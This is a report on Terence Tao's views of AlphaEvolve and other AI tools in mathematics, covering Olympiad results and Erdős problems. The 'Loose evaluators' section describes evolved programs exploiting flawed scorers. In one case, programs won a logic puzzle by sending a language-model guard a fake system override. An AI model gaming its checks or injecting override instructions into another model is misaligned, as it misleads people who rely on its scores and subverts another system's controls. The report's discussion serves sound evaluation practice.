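# Terence Tao's Public Assessments of AlphaEvolve and AI Tools for Mathematics

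## Who Terence Tao is and how AlphaEvolve searches

Terence Tao, born in Adelaide in 1975, is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. He works mainly in analysis, number theory and combinatorics, and won the Fields Medal in 2006. Since 2007 he has written a blog, *What's New*, and he posts shorter remarks on Mathstodon, a social network server for mathematicians. His interest in computer-assisted proof predates the current AI models. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Kevin Hartnett, 2026) quotes his prediction on a 2014 panel that software would one day check papers and flag the steps it could not follow. In October 2023 Tao began to learn Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. His first attempt, on a ten-page argument, took nearly a month, partly because Lean requires even obvious steps to be justified. For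 example, he had to find a lemma to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. Within weeks he was directing volunteers who put a much more important proof of his into Lean. In September 2024 he started Equational Theories, a public project to settle 22 million small questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Simple scripts resolved more than 99% of them within days. Tao was looking for mathematics that splits into many small pieces, each of which a machine can check, and AlphaEvolve suits that interest.

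AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite computer programs repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring ones. Tao is a collaborator on the system rather than an outside reviewer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began working on it in January 2025 with two DeepMind mathematicians, Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev. The four tested it on 67 problems, as described in full in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the page that announced the system, names Tao in its acknowledgements. A promotional page a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists him as a collaborator and quotes his praise for the "very useful new capabilities" that such tools give mathematicians.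 AlphaEvolve is also a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, announced a private preview for customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026.

The paper's acknowledgements list Tao's sources of support as his university chair, a research fund with private donors and the US National Science Foundation, and mention no Google money. However, he got access to AlphaEvolve through Google, and two of his co-authors worked there. That is a reason to discount his favourable remarks slightly, but not his many unfavourable ones. The team set out to report every problem it tried, including the failures, and Tao has publicly described several of the weaknesses below.

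### From objects to programs

In a construction problem, the goal is to find an object, such as a packing or a set of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues explain their method with an example about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The task is to find a graph on 50 points that has as many edges as possible but contains no triangle and no cycle of length four. A standard approach is local search, which starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats these steps until no single change helps. The search often stops at a dead end, where no single change helps although far better graphs exist. Fifty points allow 1,225 possible edges and therefore 2^1225 graphs, and a great many of these are dead ends.

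AlphaEvolve also improves its candidates step by step, but it alters a program that produces the graph rather than the graph itself. A run needs a few simple starting programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and scores its output. The user normally writes the evaluator, which Tao also calls a verifier. For the graph problem, the score could be the number of edges, less a penalty for every triangle or four-cycle. The system puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt, together with any advice from the user, and a language model writes altered versions. Google DeepMind uses two models for this step, the fast Gemini Flash for a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for better ones. The evaluator then runs each new program within a time limit and scores it. The programs and scores go into a database, which the system uses to build the next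 prompt. The programs can grow to hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and used millions of samples from its language model, while thousands can be enough for AlphaEvolve.

It is not obvious that this should work better than flipping edges, because a call to a language model takes vastly more computation than a change to one edge, so the system may look at thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. The argument for doing it anyway is that good objects often have short descriptions. The best graph in the example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges, yet a recipe for it fits into a few lines. Take five pentagons and five pentagrams, number each set from 0 to 4, and number the corners of every figure from 0 to 4 going round. Then join corner j of pentagon h to corner hi + j of pentagram i, counting modulo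 5. A program that prints a typical dead-end graph can do little better than list its edges. A search among short programs is therefore biased towards regular objects before any scoring takes place. Several natural programs may also generate the same best object, which gives the search more than one way to reach it.

Tao gives much the same reason in a blog post of 5 November 2025, also titled "Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale". He expects the best inputs to many problems to have a structure that fairly short code can describe, or at least approximate. This is not always the case. For one inequality in the paper, the best function AlphaEvolve found was a highly irregular step function with 50,000 pieces.

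Language models also make things up, and in most uses a person has to catch the error, but in AlphaEvolve a bad program gets a low score and drops out. Tao writes in his post that the errors are even partly useful, because a few of the odd suggestions add enough variety to get a search out of a dead end. One of the team's experiments is consistent with this. On a simple test problem, a strong model needed about half as many calls as a cheap one, but runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included some calls to a cheaper model. The team suggests that the weaker model adds variance, which is plausible, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. The evaluator removes only programs that it scores poorly, so a wrong program that gets a high score stays in.

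### Search mode and generalizer mode

The team adopted its usual method after an earlier approach failed. The first problem was to find a function that keeps a large overlap with itself when shifted, and the team had the model propose functions directly. Each call to the model was slow and yielded only one function, which took almost no time to score. To use the idle evaluator, the team had it try thousands of fixed variations on each proposal. This tied the system to a search method the team had designed, and the results were poor.

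In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each use their own method to search for a good object of one fixed size, such as a packing of 11 cubes. Each program gets a set time, for example 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Each new program also starts from the best object so far, so programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do well later. The resulting chain of programs can be hard to interpret, but anyone can measure the final packing.

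In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must evolve one program that gives good objects for many sizes n, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over a range of sizes. An easy example is the old puzzle of stacking n identical blocks at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. For blocks of width 1, the maximum overhang is ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). With four blocks this is 25/24, so the top block lies entirely beyond the table's edge. The team gave AlphaEvolve a scoring function with most of the context removed, and it found the correct form after one or two rounds. The puzzle is famous, though, and the model may have recognized it despite the missing context, which makes the result weaker evidence.

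The team also found that generalizer mode worked better when they showed the model earlier solutions only for small n, which seems to encourage a general rule over a patchwork of special cases. Generalizer mode is harder than search mode, but a success can suggest a formula for every n rather than just give a good object of one size. A mathematician can then try to prove the formula.

### A worked example from the Olympiad

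Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, is a good test of generalizer mode. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n by n grid, without overlaps, so that each row and each column keeps exactly one uncovered square. How few tiles will do? The contest set n = 2025. One easy solution leaves the diagonal bare and fills both sides of it with strips, which takes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048. The true minimum, when n is a perfect square, is n + 2√n − 3. Since √2025 = 45, that makes 2,112 tiles for the contest problem. For n = 4 it makes 5, and the arrangement is small enough to print, with a letter for each tile and a dot for each uncovered square:

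```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty, so lower scores were better. Any overlap made the penalty infinite. Otherwise, each row and column added the difference between 1 and its number of uncovered squares. A single tile covering the whole 4 by 4 grid therefore scores 1 + 8 = 9, which makes it a poor solution. The prompt included the best earlier programs and their tilings for several small n, often with encouragement to extend the pattern. AlphaEvolve found the optimal arrangement for all perfect squares. Some evolved programs generated the pattern directly, while others arrived at it without any principle that would explain why they worked. According to Tao's post, no leading language model could find the arrangement at the time, although some had reached gold-medal scores on the contest overall.

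The team helped by narrowing the problem before the search began, which was a sensible way to set up an experiment. It asked for a program that works for all n but scored the programs only on perfect squares, where a slightly different and evidently easier construction is optimal. The results for other values of n were uneven.

More importantly, the arrangement is only part of a solution. A tiling with 2,112 tiles proves that the minimum is at most 2,112. Proving that 2,111 tiles can never be enough requires reasoning about all possible tilings at once, because there are far too many to check individually. Georgiev and colleagues call this the more difficult part of the problem and say that AlphaEvolve cannot currently handle it. In construction problems generally, finding an object proves a bound on only one side, and the other bound needs a separate argument. Tao allows for a few exceptions,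 where the second bound can also be proved by finding an object, this time for a matching "dual" problem.

### Loose evaluators

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score highest, so if the evaluator doesn't fully capture the real problem, the results are likely to exploit the gap. This can happen without any intent, because a program that exploits the gap by chance outscores the legitimate ones, and AlphaEvolve builds the next generation from it.

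Tao's post gives the example of a question from Paul Erdős that comes down to whether some convex polygon has, for every vertex, four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team's first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon placed many of the vertices almost on top of each other, so their distances passed as equal. The published evaluator scales the polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so bunching the vertices makes the score much worse. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices for each vertex, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

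The moving sofa problem, which is to find the shape of largest area that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1, needed similar care. AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a list of shifts and turns, and the evaluator starts with a large shape and removes whatever leaves the corridor along the way. If the evaluator checks only the listed positions, the shape can pass through a wall between two of them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside at all times. The system still came within 0.02% of the known optimum, an area of about 2.2195. It also found a sofa for a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, with a volume of at least 1.81 by the strict count and about 1.84 by the team's estimate. Both figures are higher than the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

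Another experiment produced false scores for a reason other than rounding. The team wanted to know the minimum share of possible triangles in a graph with a given share of the possible edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and gave a better score to a smaller area under the lines. The area soon fell below the theoretical minimum, because a straight line between two achievable points can pass through combinations that no graph achieves. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points to exploit this as much as possible. The team replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, and the search then converged to the right curve. They could spot the mistake because the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved what the right curve is. On an open problem, where the optimum is unknown, a false record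 can look real until someone examines the object itself.

Tao's general remedy is to compute with exact numbers, or with intervals guaranteed to contain the true value, and to assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. This takes a fair amount of human work for each problem and makes the evaluators slower. For one question about Fourier transforms, the team tried a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, knowing that it could be exploited, and a slower one that used exact fractions.

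Exact arithmetic does not help when the evaluator relies on a language model. In a side experiment, the evolved programs had to question three guards in a logic puzzle to find the door with $110 behind it, and a cheap language model played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the model could not reliably answer its convoluted questions. Later programs earned the full $110 by sending the guard a fake system override that ordered it to tell the truth.

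## What 67 problems showed about scale and new ideas

By late May 2025 the team had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the problems were already solved, and on those a match was the best possible outcome. The improvements differ a lot in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it; the previous record was 592. It packed 11 unit cubes into a cube of side 2.8945, down from about 2.9121. For a constant in Erdős's "minimum overlap" problem, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

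A standard method can produce a better number on a problem that few people have worked on, so an improvement does not require a new idea. A result is conceptually novel if it relies on an idea outside the field's existing standard methods, and the only way to judge that is to examine each construction.

### Many problems at low cost

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the team started a new one every day or two. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. In a November 2025 post, Tao makes a similar comparison with what an expert user of ordinary optimization software might achieve. He sees scale as AlphaEvolve's advantage, because the team could adapt the prompts and evaluators from one problem to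 related ones.

One typical problem is to choose a distribution on the non-negative numbers that maximizes the probability that the sum of three independent draws is less than twice a fourth draw. For about six months, the best known probability was 0.367. AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 within a few hours, using a simple setup with no expert hints. That was competitive for so little work, but the mathematicians Bellec and Fritz reached 0.4007 with their own methods.

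The team's cost figure comes from an autocorrelation problem. Two independent random numbers between −1/4 and 1/4 have the same distribution, and the goal is to choose that distribution so that the probability density of their sum has the lowest possible peak. The uniform distribution gives a peak of 2, and no distribution can get below 1.28. The previous record was 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the old record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. That figure excludes the computing time for the evaluators and the team's own time. The problem was also easy, and the team used it for testing because candidates are quick to score. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, described below, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

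### Kakeya sets

The finite field Kakeya problem is a good test of conceptual novelty because the earlier work is easy to compare. Take a prime p and let every coordinate be a whole number from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo p. In three dimensions this gives p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the task is to find the smallest such set. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size

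p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for all primes p that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. When p = 5, it uses 53 of the 125 points.

The mathematicians Bukh and Chao already had a bound with the same first two terms, plus an error that grows at most in proportion to p, so AlphaEvolve improved only a lower-order term. For p = 101, the new set has 266,501 points, so a change of p points is about 0.04%. The leading term could not be improved, because every Kakeya set in three dimensions has at least p³/(2 − 1/p)² points, which is more than p³/4. Like earlier constructions, the new one uses quadratic residues, the remainders that square numbers leave modulo p.

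To get from the pattern to a proof, the team gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and an informal proof. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind proof system, then rewrote the proof in Lean. This step worked because the argument, though long, was elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything the proof needed.

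The same chain of tools only partly worked in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a construction of size p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of order p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof connected the error to elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve, and gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. AlphaProof could not handle the proof, so the team checked it by hand. The team also thought at first that the construction improved on the literature more than it did, but then discovered that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same one. After simple changes of variable, the two constructions agree exactly outside a three-dimensional part of the space. The remaining improvement was a more precise estimate of the error.

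### Possible leakage from training data

The team had not given AlphaEvolve Bukh and Chao's paper, but its language models may have been trained on it, which could explain the overlap. When a reader of Tao's post asked about this, Tao replied that several of AlphaEvolve's constructions beat everything in the literature, and that he was quite confident these did not come from the training data. He was unsure about the Bukh–Chao case, where AlphaEvolve might have used the paper directly, found the construction independently, or started from similar work and optimized it into nearly the same construction.

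As Tao argues, the model cannot have copied a record construction that did not yet exist. But it may well have seen the technique that leads to it, and conceptual novelty depends on the technique. The 36 matches are even weaker evidence of novelty because, as Tao writes, the model often proposed the best answer to well-known problems almost at once. When the answer was a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, the team had to disguise the problem heavily before AlphaEvolve tried anything else.

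### Constructions that led people to theorems

Some of the most useful constructions were not the best ones. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians conjecture that such a set must contain almost the whole space, so the task is to leave out as many points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve left out the points on certain algebraic surfaces. Closer analysis showed that this was worse than leaving out points at random, which Tao admits was an obvious thing to try. He then combined the two approaches by removing random quadratic surfaces, with some further cleanup. The combined construction leaves out more points than either approach alone, about 2.44 p² log p for large p. People wrote the proof and also came up with adding randomness, the step that made the construction work.

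In the arithmetic Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve's examples suggested a general theorem. Let X and Y be random whole numbers, which may depend on each other. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. The problem is to find how large the entropy of X − Y can be if X, Y and X + Y each have entropy at most h. It is at most 2h, because X and Y together determine X − Y. The best constant to replace the 2 lies between 1.77898 and 11/6, or about 1.833, and AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. With an added condition on X + 2Y, it raised the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668.

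The team then had AlphaEvolve write one program for hundreds of variants, and the distributions it produced looked like bell curves on a grid. This led Tao to study what happens when X + (a/b)Y takes the place of X − Y, for a fraction a/b in lowest terms other than 0 and 1. He proved that the best constant C satisfies

2 − c₂/log(2 + |a| + |b|) ≤ C ≤ 2 − c₁/log(2 + |a| + |b|)

for some fixed positive numbers c₁ and c₂. As the fraction gets more complicated, the constant therefore rises slowly towards the trivial limit of 2. Tao writes on his blog that the lower bound came from the shape of AlphaEvolve's examples, while the upper bound came from known kinds of entropy inequality. A bell curve is a standard guess in this area. The useful information was that it worked well in so many cases.

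A later experiment comes closest to conceptual novelty. In October 2025 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about the orders of a deck of n cards. One order counts as smaller than another if a chain of permitted swaps leads up from the first to the second, and an interval consists of all the orders between two given ones. Ellenberg and four colleagues wanted intervals that scored high on a measure of complexity. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code, and Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when n was a power of 2. AlphaEvolve was only optimizing the score, and it was the mathematicians who worked out from those five lines that the intervals were high-dimensional cubes, a structure that specialists had overlooked for decades.

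These cases fit the conclusion of Georgiev and colleagues' paper. They write that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new insight. All four authors share this view, including the two from Google DeepMind, who had some reason to claim more.

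### Failures

AlphaEvolve did poorly in analytic number theory. One task was to design "sieve weights", which give elementary approximations to the prime number theorem, the law for how often primes occur. AlphaEvolve made little use of the number-theoretic structure, even with expert hints. Tao says the team may have written poor prompts, or such problems may be less suited to this kind of search.

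AlphaEvolve also disproved no major conjecture. For several famous ones, including those of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko, it found only the extreme cases that mathematicians already knew. Tao suggests that the conjectures may be true, or that AlphaEvolve may have tried only the obvious constructions, which others had already tried in private and never reported. The first explanation was correct for two of the three, which were proved in 2026. Sendov's conjecture says that if all zeros of a polynomial lie in the unit disk, then each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative vanishes. Lech Mazur proved it, and Tao then simplified the argument. Under human direction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly all the code for a Lean version of the simplified proof, *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*. For Crouzeix's conjecture, which limits how large a polynomial of a matrix can be,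 MathWorld's *Crouzeix's Conjecture* credits the proof to Jin, with the key argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) still listed Sidorenko's conjecture as open in October.

Tao sees some value in such negative results. He would like mathematicians to run a tool like AlphaEvolve on any new conjecture before they propose it, and to record what it fails to find. He warns, though, that a failed search is far from conclusive. In his 2026 endorsement on Google DeepMind's page, he first mentions using it to quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples.

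An improved bound can still be far from the true value. For a finite set A of whole numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements and A − A the set of all differences. One of the 67 problems is to find the smallest exponent C for which |A + A|/|A| is never more than (|A − A|/|A|)^C. Earlier bounds placed C between 1.0598 and 2, and AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 1.1219. A later Lean proof, *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, uses an explicit construction to show that C is exactly 2, which means AlphaEvolve closed about 7% of the gap between the old lower bound and the true value.

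### How much the experts helped

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can work through large classes of problems without extensive expert supervision. But they also write that it always did much better when a subject expert used it, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always significantly improved the results.

One of their experiments tested the effect of a very small hint. It involved Nikodym sets in two dimensions, over a number system with q elements, where q is the square of a prime. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then ran it again, telling it that the better size was possible but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a small constant times q^(3/2), and eventually matched the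 known result in several different ways.

That hint was available only because someone had already solved the problem. On an open problem, a user could only guess the right target. Other hints were more substantial. AlphaEvolve could not improve the record for difference bases, which are small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, until the team gave it code for a classical construction by Singer. For the autocorrelation record, they told it about a search method from the literature. In another problem, the task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums over every d-th term stay between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 on its own, and 380 in the same time when advised to try roughly multiplicative sequences.

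The claim about supervision holds best for routine work. Someone who knows little about a field can often use AlphaEvolve to match results in the literature in a day or two, and sometimes improve on them slightly. But most of the best results needed a person who knew which construction or method to suggest, and this team included Tao. So the 67 problems are weak evidence of what a user without such colleagues would achieve.

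### What happened to the records

Another of AlphaEvolve's records lasted eight days. The problem concerns sets A and B with few distinct sums but many distinct differences, and the aim is to make an exponent θ as large as possible. Any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0, and has at most 2 max(U) + 1 differences, gives the lower bound

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U|/|U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1).

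For example, U = {0, 1, 3} has 7 differences and 6 sums, which gives about 1.079. A construction from 2007 had reached 1.14465. In a free search, AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584, which Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2025. On 22 May, Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, reached 1.173050 by modifying the 2007 construction. His set has more than 10^43546 elements, too many for any program to list, so he needed an explicit construction whose sums and differences he could count.

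Tao responded on Mathstodon that he did not want to divide the two approaches into winners and losers. He wrote that the advantages of a tool like AlphaEvolve are "more in the direction of breadth rather than depth". It can scan many problems for places where the literature is easy to improve, and experts can then concentrate on those. In 2026 he expressed a similar view of AI models in general, telling Quanta Magazine that they are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". He added that the successes are scattered among many unreported failures.

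Later AI systems have worked on the same records. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem, and reports new records for minimum overlap and an autocorrelation problem. Some gains since then have been tiny, such as an autocorrelation improvement of 0.00000004 listed in *EinsteinArena new SOTA*, a collection of results by AI agents. Tao and two other mathematicians, Davis and Ivanisvili, now track such bounds in *A curated collection of optimization constants* (2026). The last column below comes from a June 2026 copy of that list, whose maintainers warn that they do not certify the entries.

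| Problem | Better if | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.502862 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| Sums and differences (θ) | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1740744 |
| Arithmetic Kakeya, with the condition on X + 2Y | higher | 1.61226 | 1.668 | 1.674734 |

AlphaEvolve accounts for most of the progress on the autocorrelation and arithmetic Kakeya problems. The later gains are slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's on sums and differences, and roughly twenty times as large on minimum overlap.

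## What counts as an AI result: Olympiad scores and Erdős problems

Anyone can check one of AlphaEvolve's records by measuring the object it found. Contest scores and claims about open problems are harder to judge. A score depends on the test conditions. A claim to have solved an open problem is correct only if nobody had solved it before, and its significance depends on how many other problems the AI tried and failed to solve.

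### Test conditions at the Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO, the threshold for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, the tiling problem on which AlphaEvolve did well. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Google DeepMind worked with the IMO, whose president confirmed its score.

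Tao responded in a Mathstodon post, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Tao argued that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a tool gets and how people report the results, so a task is not simply within or beyond the ability of current AI. On each of the real contest's two days, students have four and a half hours to solve three problems alone with pen and paper. Tao imagined a team leader who changes these rules. A team that might not always reach bronze could then reliably win gold, even though the students would still write every solution. The table compares his changes with the conditions OpenAI described.

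| Tao's change to the contest | OpenAI's stated conditions |
|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time for them | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; no figure for computing power |
| The leader rewrites the questions | The model read the official statements |
| Students may use software, textbooks or the internet | No tools and no internet |
| All six students work together | No details |
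| The leader suggests approaches and warns of dead ends | No details |
| The leader submits only the best of the six solutions | No details |
| A team that fails withdraws without anyone knowing | OpenAI announced its result only after the contest |

OpenAI also said, in general terms, that its model followed the same rules as the contestants. Its statements answer the worries about tools and rewritten questions, but only partly answer the one about time, because a company with enough chips can fit far more work into four and a half hours than a student can. They also leave open whether OpenAI ran many attempts and kept the best. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes that AI models often work this way, and that students' scores would probably improve too if they could do the same.

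Google DeepMind disclosed more about its method, including some practices on Tao's list. Its model explored several solutions in parallel, had a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and received general tips on IMO questions. General tips are probably harmless, but a specific hint can give away the solution. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the example of the fourth problem, where including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt would amount to cheating.

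Official grading does not settle these questions either. Riehl quotes the IMO's president as saying that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power used and any human involvement. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders objects to the phrase "officially graded" because consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the full IMO process.

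Some evidence suggests that conditions matter as much as Tao thinks. Riehl reports that in a separate test by the site MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other public models produced no completely correct solutions. Another group then reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly solved five of the six problems after the group added many steps around the model. Mowshowitz had not checked how much those steps helped, so the comparison is only suggestive.

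Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, unless the competing teams have no say in the test's design. He also said he would not comment on any self-reported competition result if the company had not disclosed its method in advance, and later added that he did not have any single result in mind.

Some online commenters called this denial. They said that if OpenAI's account was true, most of Tao's list did not apply to it, and that the important news was how close AI had come to mastering contest mathematics. Others replied that Tao was asking for ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers register a test beforehand so that failures become public too. Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that almost any high school student would still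 score zero with nearly all of the help on Tao's list. He also thought it was fair to run many copies of a model at once, since AI can do that in real use.

Mowshowitz is right that help alone cannot explain a score of 35, but that doesn't answer Tao's argument, which was about what the score can be compared with. The critics were right, however, about where AI performance was heading. At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also reported full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

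The conditions were also better by Tao's standard. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), says that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The InternetUA report also includes a self-reported result of the kind Tao had declined to discuss. Investor Deedy Das wrote on LinkedIn that four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, had scored 42 when he gave them the questions.

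A month later, Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability still did not come from controlled conditions. He described one exception, First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. In its second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten such problems themselves, and expert referees graded the answers. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This design removes most of the doubts on Tao's 2025 list, because the companies neither choose the conditions nor decide which results to report.

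### Old solutions to "open" problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started his website of Erdős problems in 2023, partly because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. An "open" label on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the Erdős problems, and it pointed him to a paper that contained the answer. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more, and partial solutions to another 11. Recovering forgotten proofs was useful, but people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Bloom had to correct them publicly, because GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved them.

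Even people who are trying to avoid this confusion can fall into it. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he had obtained with his friend Liam Price. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

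### Problem 728

Ten days later, on 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price produced a better example of an AI result when they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Harmonic's AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and repaired some minor errors.

On Mathstodon, Tao called this a milestone and wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He noted that Erdős's own wording was faulty and allowed trivial solutions, so the AI had solved the problem as the website's community had reconstructed its intent. The faulty wording helped explain why there was no earlier solution, he added, since the corrected version was only a few months old. He also noted that nobody had found the result in the literature, though there were similar results with similar proofs.

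In March he added that the methods had turned out to be very close to those of a 2014 paper by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who had since written a short note showing that they also solve problem 728. The AI proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly. The claim therefore held up, unlike the one about problem 333, but the result is a new application of a known method, with modest conceptual novelty.

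The word "autonomously" also needs qualification. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress when it recognized a problem as open, so he and Price learned to present problems as easier than they were. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the argument seemed to work. These steps supplied no mathematical idea, but someone had to choose the problems, write the prompts and decide when to stop. Tao was more interested in how people, including some who had no part in finding the proof, then used AI to write and rewrite readable versions of it within days.

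### Problem 1196 and unchecked proofs

The pair's later solution of problem 1196, with GPT-5.4 Pro, was more significant. The problem asks how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. The paper appeared in May 2026, and its authors include Barreto, Price, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and Tao, who was therefore a participant rather than an outside judge.

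Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. With Barreto's help he has found experts who do, but many others have not. Tao writes that the Erdős site holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves. Bloom complains of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human will ever read. A problem whose proof no expert has vouched for is neither open nor solved in the usual sense. A Lean proof removes the doubt about correctness, provided that the Lean statement matches the original question.

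### Tao's wiki and its caveats

Tao started a public wiki that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems, including literature searches and new proofs. Scientific American, drawing on the wiki, reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. Taken alone, the total would greatly overstate how many new proofs AI had produced.

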